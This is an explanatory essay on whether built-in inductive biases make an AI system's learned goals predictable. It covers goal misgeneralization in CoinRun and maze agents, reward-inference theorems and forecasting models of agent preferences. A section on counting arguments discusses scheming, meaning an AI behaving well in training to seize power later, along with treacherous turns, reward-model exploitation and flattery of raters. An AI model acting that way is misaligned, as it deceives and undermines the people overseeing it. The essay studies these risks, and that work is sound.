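# Can built-in inductive biases make an AI system's learned values more predictable than data fitting alone?

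## Values, inductive bias and what would count as predictable

Machine-learning systems get their behaviour from examples and feedback rather than from line-by-line instructions. Training adjusts a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until the network does well on the training material. Many settings of the weights do equally well on it, but some of them lead to quite different behaviour once the situation changes. A learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one of these solutions rather than another. Designers can accept the bias of a standard network trained on a large body of data. They can also build in structure by hand, such as a special architecture, named concepts and rules, an explicit model of the world, or a fixed limit on what the system may do. The question is whether such built-in structure makes it easier to predict what a system will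 end up pursuing.

### The CoinRun experiment

The standard illustration of the problem comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a single coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents to play it. The agent tries out actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its policy, the rule that turns what is on the screen into the next move, so that it collects more reward. The coin gave a reward of 10 and everything else gave 0. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the far right end, next to a wall.

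The researchers then moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach, which made the levels out-of-distribution, or unlike the situations in training. The agents still jumped and dodged competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. The result was the same across ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting weights.

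A later replication indicates how little the coin mattered. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude policy that only moves or jumps to the right. The trained agent's small lead may come entirely from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

The experiment used small networks and is now of historical interest as the first empirical demonstration of goal misgeneralization, in which a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two conditions. The system must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires in the new setting, and its behaviour there must fit some other goal and not the intended one. An agent that freezes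 or moves aimlessly when the coin is moved fails the first condition, so its failure is not goal misgeneralization.

The reward in CoinRun was correct, since agents received it only for collecting the coin. But heading right led to the coin in every training level, so a policy of heading right received the same reward as a policy of seeking the coin. No amount of correct feedback on those levels could distinguish the two policies, but different levels could. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. This remedy requires a designer who already knows that the coin needs to be separated from its position, which is easy to know in a game with one coin and much harder in a system that will meet situations nobody has listed.

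Here, "values" and "goals" mean the stable pattern in what a system pursues when options conflict, as measured by its choices. A system can have values in this sense without feelings or an inner representation of a goal, but the stable pattern must exist, and this can be checked. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, placed trained agents in mazes that held two coloured shapes and recorded which one each agent reached first over 100 episodes. They then fitted a single score to each object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted the favourite in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, although nothing in training required the agents to have consistent preferences among unfamiliar pairs.

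### Every learner has a bias

No system learns from data alone, without built-in structure. Suppose a system must answer yes or no in situations described by ten yes/no features. There are 1,024 such situations. If the training set covers 1,000 of them, 2²⁴ functions (nearly 17 million) fit every training example and differ only in the remaining 24 cases. The data give no basis for choosing among them. A textbook treatment, *7.6 Limitations*, concludes that a learner without further assumptions can only memorise.

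Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, examines the most ambitious attempt to design a prediction method that needs no assumptions, and concludes that it does not succeed. The core of the argument goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable method of predicting the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, a computer program can generate a string that defeats it. At each step, the program works out the method's prediction and writes down a digit to which the method gave a probability of one half or less. The string has a pattern, since a program generates it, but the method never converges on that pattern. Every computable prediction method therefore fails on some computable patterns.

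It therefore matters who chooses an inductive bias and which part of the system it comes from. Often nobody chooses it deliberately. *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) points out that people introduce many inductive biases on purpose, to steer learning away from unpromising solutions, while others come from the choice of architecture or training algorithm and remain poorly understood. *Neural Redshift* (2024) finds that popular networks are strongly biased towards simple functions even before training, when their weights are random, because of ordinary components such as the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for any negative input. Engineers adopted these components because they worked well. No designer asked the CoinRun agents to pursue "right" over "coin" either; Langosco and colleagues suggest that moving right was simply easier to learn.

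Biases also differ in strength. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates this with curve fitting. A designer who permits only straight lines has imposed a hard bias, so the fit can never bend, whatever the data. A designer who permits complicated curves but adds a penalty that grows with each higher power of *x* has imposed a soft bias, and the fit stays straight unless a bend matches the data well enough to outweigh the penalty. Wilson favours soft biases because they work better when the designer's assumption is only roughly true. They may be less useful for predicting what a system will learn, though, because they rule nothing out.

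Hard biases can fail in practice, though, so they still have to be checked in the finished system. Convolutional networks, the classic design for images, are designed so that shifting the picture shifts the network's response by the same amount. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which aren't designed this way, can have this property to a greater degree after training, because sampling errors inside the convolutional network disrupt it.

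### Four places for a bias

Architecture is the most familiar place to build in an inductive bias. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) describes the assumptions built into common network layers. A convolutional layer applies one small filter at every position in an image, which assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A fully connected layer, where every input can affect every output, assumes very little. These assumptions are about images rather than goals. The CoinRun agents had convolutional networks, but convolution did nothing to favour the coin over the wall as a goal. A concept bottleneck comes closer to shaping goals. This layer forces a decision to pass through named, human-readable concepts, so a CoinRun agent might have to compute "coin to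 the left" before it could pick a move.

Designers can also supply explicit symbols or a world model. Battaglia and colleagues divide structured knowledge into entities (things with attributes), relations between them, and rules that operate on both. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or a solver. In CoinRun, the network might turn the screen into a list of objects, and an ordinary program would then plan a route to whichever object the designers had named as the goal. To plan, the program needs a world model, a representation of how the world responds to actions. Anyone can then read the goal in the program's text, provided the network's label "coin" really tracks coins.

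A hard-coded constraint works from outside the learned part of the system. The usual example is a shield, a component that blocks or replaces any action a formal rule forbids. A shield could keep a CoinRun agent out of the lava whatever action its policy selected, but it would not give the agent the goal of reaching the coin.

The fourth place is the network's earlier training. Language models learn from vast amounts of text before anyone trains them for a particular job, and this leaves them with learned priors, which are inductive biases stored in the weights rather than built into the design. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these priors can matter. The researchers taught a small language model to answer quiz questions as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answered correctly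 when a question was labelled A and refused when it was labelled B. "Bob" did the reverse. They then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions alone, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to zero, because the training had selected Alice, who refuses B-labelled questions.

Because the failure was planted, the experiment cannot show how often such failures arise on their own. The accompanying mathematics is more general. Suppose the model is a mixture of fixed policies, and training shifts their shares in the direction that most increases average reward. The shares of policies that earn less than the best one shrink toward zero. If two policies tie for the best, with shares *w*₁ and *w*₂, the logarithm of the ratio *w*₁/*w*₂ grows at the rate (*w*₁ − *w*₂)(*r* − *J*), where *r*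 is the reward that both earn and *J* is the current average over the whole mixture. The rate is positive as long as the first policy starts ahead and some weaker policy still has a share. So when two goals earn the same reward, training widens whatever lead the model's history gave to one of them.

Learned priors can also change during training. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues gave models solved sums with the answers 1, 2 and 3, then an unsolved sum whose answer was not 4, to test whether a model would calculate or continue the sequence. The open model OLMo3 32B scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on the usual benchmarks rose smoothly throughout. A developer who relies on a learned prior may therefore get a different one by stopping training a little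 earlier or later, and those benchmarks would not show the difference.

### Four measures of predictability

"Predictable" can mean several things, and people easily take evidence for one as evidence for another. The table sets out four measures. In its legibility example, the CoinRun agents had two parts, an actor that picked the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward lay ahead. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and hardly changed when a coin came into view. They then built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it walked through and kept going right. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall.

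| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How much systems trained by the same recipe, differing only in random seed, differ in their values | CoinRun agents from ten seeds all ran right, so the spread was low |
| Forecast | A prediction of behaviour in new situations, made from the training recipe before any test there | Brown and Young predict which of two objects an agent will reach first from the list of goals it trained on |
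| Legibility | How far an auditor who inspects the system's internals can tell what it pursues | An auditor who read only the CoinRun critic would have named the wall as the goal, and the agent walked through it |
| Guarantee | A proof that certain behaviour cannot occur, given stated assumptions | A shielded agent provably never enters lava, if its lava detector makes no mistakes |

A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The CoinRun agents showed low spread but learned the wrong goal. Low spread is still useful, because a developer who tests one agent with a moved coin learns what the other nine will do. But it did not provide a forecast, since nobody could tell from the recipe alone that the agents would learn to go right. The reverse is just as possible with agents whose concept bottleneck computes both "coin" and "end wall". An auditor could tell which concept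 drives each finished agent's moves, yet one seed might produce a coin-seeker and the next a wall-seeker. Nobody could then tell from the recipe alone which goal a given agent would learn, though a forecast could still give the correct odds. A guarantee about lava holds equally well whether the agent has the right goal or the wrong one.

None of the four measures capability. The CoinRun agents played the game well throughout. Much of the debate over built-in knowledge is about how well systems perform. This includes the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", which holds that general methods using more computation tend to perform best. A design's performance doesn't show whether it is easier to predict.

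### Does low-level bias bear on traits such as honesty?

A more basic doubt is whether the biases that researchers understand best bear on the traits that matter for safety. Those biases are low-level, such as a preference for functions whose output changes gradually as the input changes ("low-frequency" functions), whereas the traits are things like honesty. The educational project AISafety.info describes an attempt by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to connect the two. They argued that a treacherous turn, where a system behaves well in training and turns on its operators afterwards, is an abrupt, high-frequency change, so networks are unlikely to learn it by default. In the forum discussion below the article, a commenter found the argument too vague, since nobody knows how to build a concept like deception out of low-frequency parts. The commenter thought rival arguments, which hold that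 goal-maximising systems are simple and so likely to emerge, were about equally hand-wavy. In a comment on *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda on the same forum, a reader remarked that "inductive bias" usually refers to something far more basic than scheming. The agenda's writer agreed, and tries to avoid the term for that reason.

The maze experiments suggest that the doubters may be right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour over shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, agents tended to follow shape over colour. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same family of training algorithm. If the type of network does not determine whether an agent follows colour or shape, it is unlikely to do much to determine whether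 a system learns to be honest.

But Brown and Young went on to forecast their agents' choices with good accuracy without deriving goals from low-level properties. Their model has a few variables that represent the agent's goals, and it simulates how each stage of training would change them. This worked in mazes where a handful of colours and shapes could describe every possible goal. To forecast a trait like honesty this way, researchers would first have to find the variables that represent it.

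## What mathematical results say about inferring goals from data

### No free lunch

The learner in the earlier example has seen 1,000 of 1,024 possible situations, and 2²⁴ functions fit its training data. In each of the 24 unseen situations, half of those functions output yes and half output no. If all of them are equally likely to be the true one, the learner will be right in 12 of the 24 on average, whatever it guesses. A learner that continues the obvious pattern does no better than one that reverses it. This is the "no free lunch" result, which states that no learning method beats any other on cases outside its training data when performance is averaged over every possible problem with equal weight.

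The proof depends on weighting all functions equally, but almost all of them have no pattern, and real problems are not drawn from them at random. *Neural Redshift* includes a network designed to have no preference between slowly and rapidly changing functions. Engineers can train it like any other network, but it is useless in practice because it lacks that preference. So a learner needs a bias that suits its problems. This does not mean someone must build the bias in by hand, since the biases of standard networks suit many real problems well.

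A learner that has seen all 1,024 situations knows the function completely. Goals are harder to infer, because even knowing what a person would do in every situation may not be enough to tell what the person wants.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function, a numerical score for actions or outcomes, from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey this field and its counterpart in economics in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and report that in both, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward never changes which action is best. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer who can choose the right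 environments can remove the rest of the ambiguity if the person always acts optimally.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that condition. They give the observer the most that data could provide, which is the person's whole policy *π*, or what the person would do in every situation. They treat the policy as the result of two hidden parts. The reward *R* scores each action in each situation. The planner *p*, which includes all the person's biases and mistakes, turns a reward into behaviour. A pair fits if *p*(*R*) = *π*, and the observer has to infer both parts from *π* alone.

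The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (2018) shows that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy *π*, so that planner and reward function together fit the behaviour.

For example, a woman picks fruit over cake at lunch but cake over fruit late at night, when she is tired. Most people would say that she wants to eat fruit and makes a mistake when tired. The table lists that explanation and four others. The last column shows what a helper would serve her at lunch and at night if it treated each row's reward as what she wants.

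| Split | Reward | Planner | Helper serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Fruit 1, cake 0 | Picks the higher score, but the lower one when tired | Fruit, fruit |
| Reward whatever she did | 1 for fruit at lunch and cake at night, otherwise 0 | Always picks the higher score | Fruit, cake |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 for fruit at lunch and cake at night, otherwise 0 | Always picks the lower score | Cake, fruit |
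| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Picks fruit at lunch and cake at night, whatever the reward | Anything |
| Intended split, negated | Fruit −1, cake 0 | Picks the lower score, but the higher one when tired | Cake, cake |

All five splits reproduce her behaviour exactly, but every possible menu is the best choice under at least one of them. More observation cannot help, because the observer already knows everything she would do.

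### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended split

The usual way around a no-free-lunch result is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a split's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the behaviour *π*, so a program for any split that fits cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for *π* itself. The middle three splits in the table need only that program and a few extra lines. For example, the program for "reward whatever she did" computes her action, scores it 1 and scores everything else 0. These degenerate splits are therefore about as simple as any fitting split can be. Negating the intended split takes only two minus signs, so the negated version is about as simple as the original.

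The proofs of these results assume that the programming language can express these small operations briefly. The assumption is needed because someone could invent a language in which the intended split is written as a single symbol. Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Counting running time as well as program length does not rule out the indifferent planner, which runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three degenerate splits, but not a mixture that uses one of them in half of all situations and another in the rest.

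The last step, that the intended split is more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for it informally, on the grounds that the intended split must record how large each human error is. In one experiment on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the planner has to include such differences and classify them as errors, and people disagree about what counts as an error. This shows that the intended split is complex, but not that it is more complex than the degenerate ones, since human behaviour is complex too. If brains really do produce behaviour from something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might use the intended split, which would then be among the simplest. Even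 so, a preference for simplicity could not distinguish it from its negation.

### Assumptions that would settle it

The observer in the theorem can already predict every action but cannot tell which actions are mistakes. The theorem therefore does not rule out forecasting behaviour, but it matters when a system has to learn what people want and then do better than they do, and when an auditor has to decide whether a system's odd choice was an error or part of its goal.

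Armstrong and Mindermann argue that inferring goals also requires normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply these. They hope that a small set would be enough and that the rest could be inferred from data. They also point out that people constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree, so people must already share such assumptions.

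The standard assumption is that people do what is best for them, apart from random slips. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used this assumption to estimate travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, which improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. The assumption works less well when mistakes are systematic. If someone eats cake every night despite preferring not to, an observer who allows only for random slips will conclude that they want cake at night. Learning from people's stated preferences also requires assumptions about their choices. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) analyses when unlimited comparisons would reveal a person's reward function, but the answer depends on an assumed model of how people choose.

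An auditor who can inspect a decision-maker's internal workings has more evidence about its goals than one who sees only its actions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money, or she may want to lose in order to flatter him. They write a short program for each motive. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates it from the opponent's confident manner and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but anyone who reads them can see which goal each one serves. This supports building in structure, but only if a variable called "card estimate" actually holds an estimate based on the cards.

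Training on human language might supply the missing assumptions without anyone specifying them. For example, people often describe eating cake late at night as a lapse. These remarks are also behaviour, and taking them at face value is itself a normative assumption. But a model that predicts them well probably has some concept of a lapse, which it could use as a learned prior.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith estimates how much of a model a concept like honesty takes up. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters (weights) uses at most 1% of them for 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average, or a millionth of the model. Once the model has the concept, making it the model's goal may take far less information, because picking out one of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes no more than 50 bits on average. On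 these figures, which are guesses, a preference for simplicity would have little effect on whether training makes honesty the model's goal, and a model can have the concept without pursuing it.

### What architecture settles before training

The shortest program is a theoretical ideal, and real networks have their own kind of simplicity. *Neural Redshift* measured it by giving networks random weights, running them on a regular grid of inputs, and checking how rapidly the outputs changed across the grid and how well a standard compression method could shorten them. Networks with ReLU units were biased towards simple patterns whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With sine or tanh units, the patterns became much more complicated as depth and weights grew. Making the layers wider had no effect. Changing the units in an untrained GPT-2, an early language model, also changed how complicated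 its output was.

This preferred complexity still matters after training. In one test, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a band of colour, and the training labels matched both. Networks that favoured simple functions relied on the colour, while those that favoured moderately complicated ones were better at using the digit. When the preferred complexity rose beyond a certain point, accuracy on the digit fell again. As in CoinRun, two rules earned the same score in training, but here the network's design affected which one it learned. A measurement taken before training therefore partly predicted what the network would do afterwards.

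The same method could help with values if the intended goal and its rivals differed in complexity, and if someone knew which was more complex. Nobody knows, for example, whether being honest is more or less complex than only appearing honest. The networks in the digit test were also small, and the measures did not capture visible differences between the patterns that different units produce.

The method cannot show whether a goal or its exact opposite is more likely. Flipping the sign of every weight and offset in the last layer of one of these random networks negates the function it computes. Both versions are equally simple and equally likely under the random weights. If such a network computed a reward, its architecture would not favour that reward over its negative, and only training could make one more likely than the other.

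### The dispute over counting arguments

Similar reasoning appears in a dispute about scheming, which means behaving well during training as a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith sets out what he calls the counting argument. A system that earns high reward without scheming needs a fairly specific goal, such as collecting the gold coins that its trainers reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would help it achieve that goal later. On this argument, more possible schemers than non-schemers earn high reward, so training will probably produce a schemer.

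The argument is weakest where it infers that training will probably produce a schemer because more of the possible goals are schemer-like, and Carlsmith himself doubts this step. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training could rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 extra steps would overcome those odds, and that is not many in a large training run. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version of the argument, which says that many routes lead to scheming, so it should be taken seriously unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. He calls this version "unprincipled and informal".

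Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. Their example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit the training data is 19,999 raised to the power 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions give wrong answers to new sums, yet trained networks do generalise to new sums. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that fit their training data but did no better than chance on other data. Ordinary training still produced networks that generalise, even though the weights of the two kinds of network were close.

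The example defeats any argument that treats all functions as equally likely. But defenders of the counting argument, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied in the discussion below the essay that the count should be of programs, not functions. Many more programs implement a simple function than a complex one. If a memory holds *N* bits and a rule needs only *k* of them, the other bits can take any value, so 2^(*N*−*k*) settings of the memory implement the rule. A rule that is 10 bits shorter has 1,024 times as many settings. A program for addition is much shorter than a list of 992 unrelated answers, so counting programs correctly predicts that networks generalise.

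This repairs the method, but the conclusion about scheming now depends on whether a schemer takes fewer bits to specify than an honest system. Nobody knows how to calculate that for a real network. Carlsmith's rough figures suggest that a simpler goal would reduce the number of bits only very slightly, and a schemer may need extra machinery to work out when to behave well and when to stop.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares picking a "random goal" to Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord (a straight line between two points on a circle) is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if one picks its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. A "random goal" is just as undefined until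 someone describes how training selects it. A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of choosing. The writer replied that very few possible DNA sequences produce animals with legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. The writer still gives counting arguments some weight, but less when they are further from how training works.

The CoinRun results partly support Belrose and Pope. Moving 2% of the coins in the training levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, even though countless strange goals would also have fitted those levels. Another commenter on their essay pointed out that those agents were far too simple to scheme. For a system that can scheme, every goal fits every training example, because behaving well is the best way to pursue any goal. More varied examples would then not separate good goals from bad ones. The dispute therefore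 depends partly on whether a system acquires good goals before it can scheme.

Belrose and Pope also deny that a system has a goal apart from its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planner that asks a language model for many plans, then picks the one that a second network rates least likely to cause a malpractice lawsuit. The planner's explicit objective is to avoid lawsuits, but if it searched through enough plans, it would probably find one that exploits errors in the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating. If they are right, designers cannot infer a system's values solely from the objective they write into it.

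### Does simplicity help competence more than values?

Even if a preference for simplicity makes networks generalise well, it may improve their competence more than their values. The environment corrects many errors of competence. A CoinRun agent that misjudges a jump dies whatever its goal is, but an agent that prefers the wall to the coin loses no reward as long as the coin is next to the wall. People have to correct errors in values. A commenter on *Will Capabilities Generalise More* describes the relevant feedback as whatever a human looks at to notice problems. If human raters reward flattery, the simplest rule that fits their ratings may be to flatter them.

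No theorem supports this argument, but it fits the CoinRun result, where the agents kept their skill on new levels but not the intended goal. Belrose and Pope take the opposite view because they regard goals as patterns in behaviour, so a system that learns from examples of helpful behaviour should usually turn out helpful. But they accept that training data can contain conflicting patterns, and that nobody yet knows which ones a system will follow in situations unlike those in training.

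## Experiments on agents trained without built-in structure

Small maze-running agents provide a baseline for judging built-in structure. They use standard neural networks, and researchers give them no concepts, rules or map. Training them takes little compute, so researchers can make hundreds and compare the goals they learn.

### One recipe, many seeds

Langosco and colleagues' maze agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why, and whether other agents trained the same way would also choose the gem. They first found a flaw in the original test. The software shrank each picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before passing it to the agent, which erased the line in about half of the levels but the gem in only about a fifth.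 The agent often went to the gem when its picture contained no red line.

They therefore built a simpler maze of 5 × 5 squares, with no dead ends and with objects in pure colours that stayed visible. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained over 1,000 agents, in groups of at least 100 that differed only in random seed, which also determined the training levels. In each test, an agent faced 1,000 new mazes that usually held two objects. Trained agents took about 4 steps to reach one of them, compared with 96 for random movement, so the researchers could tell a competent agent with an unintended goal from one that had stopped working. Agents stepped on an object by accident about 20% of the time on the way to another, so choosing an object in 80% of mazes counted as a full preference.

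Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents chose the line and others chose the gem. How much the agents' goals appear to vary therefore depends on the test as well as on how they were trained. A developer who had tested only the red line would have thought that the agents had nearly the same goals.

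This happens because the network receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either one. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
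| Yellow line (the training goal) | Line | Line |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |

An agent that relies on the red channel cannot detect a green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the green channel cannot distinguish the green line from the yellow line used in training, so it goes to the line. Training rewards both kinds of agent equally, and the random seed determines which one develops. The textured backgrounds in the first mazes contained more of some colours than others, which probably made one channel more useful. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained new agents on black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines became much more alike.

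The researchers checked this explanation by offering each agent a red line and a green line, which should reveal the colour channel it relies on. That preference predicted each agent's choice between the yellow gem and the red line with an R² of 0.56, meaning it accounted for 56% of the variation among agents. The apparent preference for colour over shape was largely an arbitrary choice of channel.

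The other results remain unexplained. A red line on a black background appears only in the red channel, so the researchers expected agents trained on it to keep following the line. But when these agents had to choose between a red gem and a yellow line, which looks identical in the red channel, about half chose each.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three color channels, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A single case gives only a rough idea of how common such agents are. But if the true rate is one in 512, a developer who trained ten agents would have about a 2% chance of getting at least one, and would need to train about 1,500 for a 95% chance. Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that retraining a frontier AI model that often would be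 too expensive for anyone. A developer can still test the model it will use, but would find a preference like Agent-439's only by offering the right pair of objects.

### Forecasting goals from the training history

Agents with different seeds may still share tendencies that come from their training, so forecasting may still be possible. Brown and Young looked for such tendencies by varying the training history instead of the seed. Each goal in their mazes was an object with one of three colours and one of four shapes, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one goal, and others trained on two in sequence. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. The researchers trained 298 agents and tested each in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. The objects included a colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal.

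A single ranking fitted to each agent's choices correctly predicted which option the agent preferred in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. Because the ranking was fitted to the same agent's choices, this result doesn't show that an agent's preferences can be predicted before observing it choose.

The forecasts come from a separate model called latent policy gradients, which is given only an agent's training history. The model treats an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and shape, and a higher value makes the agent more likely to go to the object. Training on a goal raises its value towards a target. A "saliency matrix" determines how the increase is divided among features. It describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much training on one affects the value of another. The model uses the same 57 parameters for every agent, 55 of them in this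 matrix, while each agent's own network has 4.8 million.

In symbols, *w* is a list of hidden variables, *S* is the saliency matrix, and *φ* describes the goal object, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each one it lacks. The goal's value is *φ* · *Sw*. If training starts from *w*₀, has no distractor and continues until the value reaches the target *T*, it ends at

*w* = *w*₀ + [(*T* − *φ* · *Sw*₀) / ‖*S*ᵀ*φ*‖²] *S*ᵀ*φ*

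The numerator is the amount by which the goal's value falls short of the target. The rest of the formula spreads that shortfall over the hidden variables. Training makes the smallest change to *w* that brings the goal up to its target value. Geometrically, it projects *w* onto the flat surface formed by all the settings that give the goal that value.

In a simple case, *S* is the identity matrix, so the network learns all features equally readily and training on one has no effect on another. All values start at 0, and the target is 1. The agent trains on a red cross and then on a red ring.

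| Stage | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After the red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| After the red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The red cross starts with a value of 0, which is 1 short of the target, so "red" and "cross" gain 0.5 each. The red ring then starts at 0.5 because it is red. It is 0.5 short, so "red" and "ring" gain 0.25 each. In the reverse order, "red" again ends at 0.75, but "ring" ends at 0.5 and "cross" at 0.25.

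The agent in the table trained most recently on red rings, but it values a red cross at 1.25 and a red ring at 1. The model therefore predicts that when the agent reaches one of the two, it will be the cross about 56% of the time. If the second goal had been a blue ring, the two goals would have shared no feature, and all four features would have ended at 0.5 regardless of the training order. Similarly, order could strongly affect the real agents' values when two goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect when the goals had nothing in common.

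Over all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the favourite in 87.71% of pairs, again excluding near-ties. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowers the figure to 79.03%. The researchers had fitted the model to these same agents, which could have inflated its accuracy. But when they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time, the average error rose only from 0.1513 to 0.1532. Guessing that every outcome is equally likely gives an error of 0.3679. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and used it to forecast those with two. The error was 0.1851, about half that of guessing.

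A simpler model that used only the last stage of training picked the favourite in 77.28% of pairs. One that used every stage but left out their order scored 87.10%, almost as high as the full model, so earlier goals clearly affect the agent's preferences. The evidence that goals accumulate over training is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the order effects in the worked example.

### Do the two maze studies conflict?

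Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed can change what an agent pursues, while Brown and Young forecast their agents' goals without using the seed. But Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history, so they did not measure how much agents with the same history differ. They suggest that their many similar histories serve much the same purpose as extra seeds. This argument has some merit, since large random differences between agents would have made the held-out histories hard to forecast. However, many of the two-stage agents started as copies of the same 12 one-stage agents, so a held-out agent could share its first stage, including its seed, with agents that Brown and Young had used to fit the model. A rare outlier like Agent-439 would also barely affect an average over hundreds of agents.

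The studies also seem to disagree about colour and shape, since Brown and Young's agents tended to follow shape and most of the yellow-line agents followed colour. The choice of colours may explain part of this difference. Red, blue and green each use a single channel in Brown and Young's mazes, while yellow uses two, so only the yellow-line agents could follow either of two channels. This cannot explain all of the difference, because agents trained on a red line also had only one channel and split evenly.

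Shape also has an advantage only on average. In the fitted saliency matrix, training on a red cross adds about twice as much value to "cross" as to "red", but training on a red diamond adds more to "red" than to "diamond". Consistent with this, the agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. Brown and Young used only one network architecture, so another might rank the features differently.

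An older experiment on image recognition suggests how both studies could be right. Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, trained 15 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. They showed each network an object and checked whether it matched the object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. All 15 networks leaned towards shape, but the seed affected how strongly. They chose shape 62.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points, although their accuracy on ordinary images was almost identical. With a different set of photographs, the average was 95.8%.

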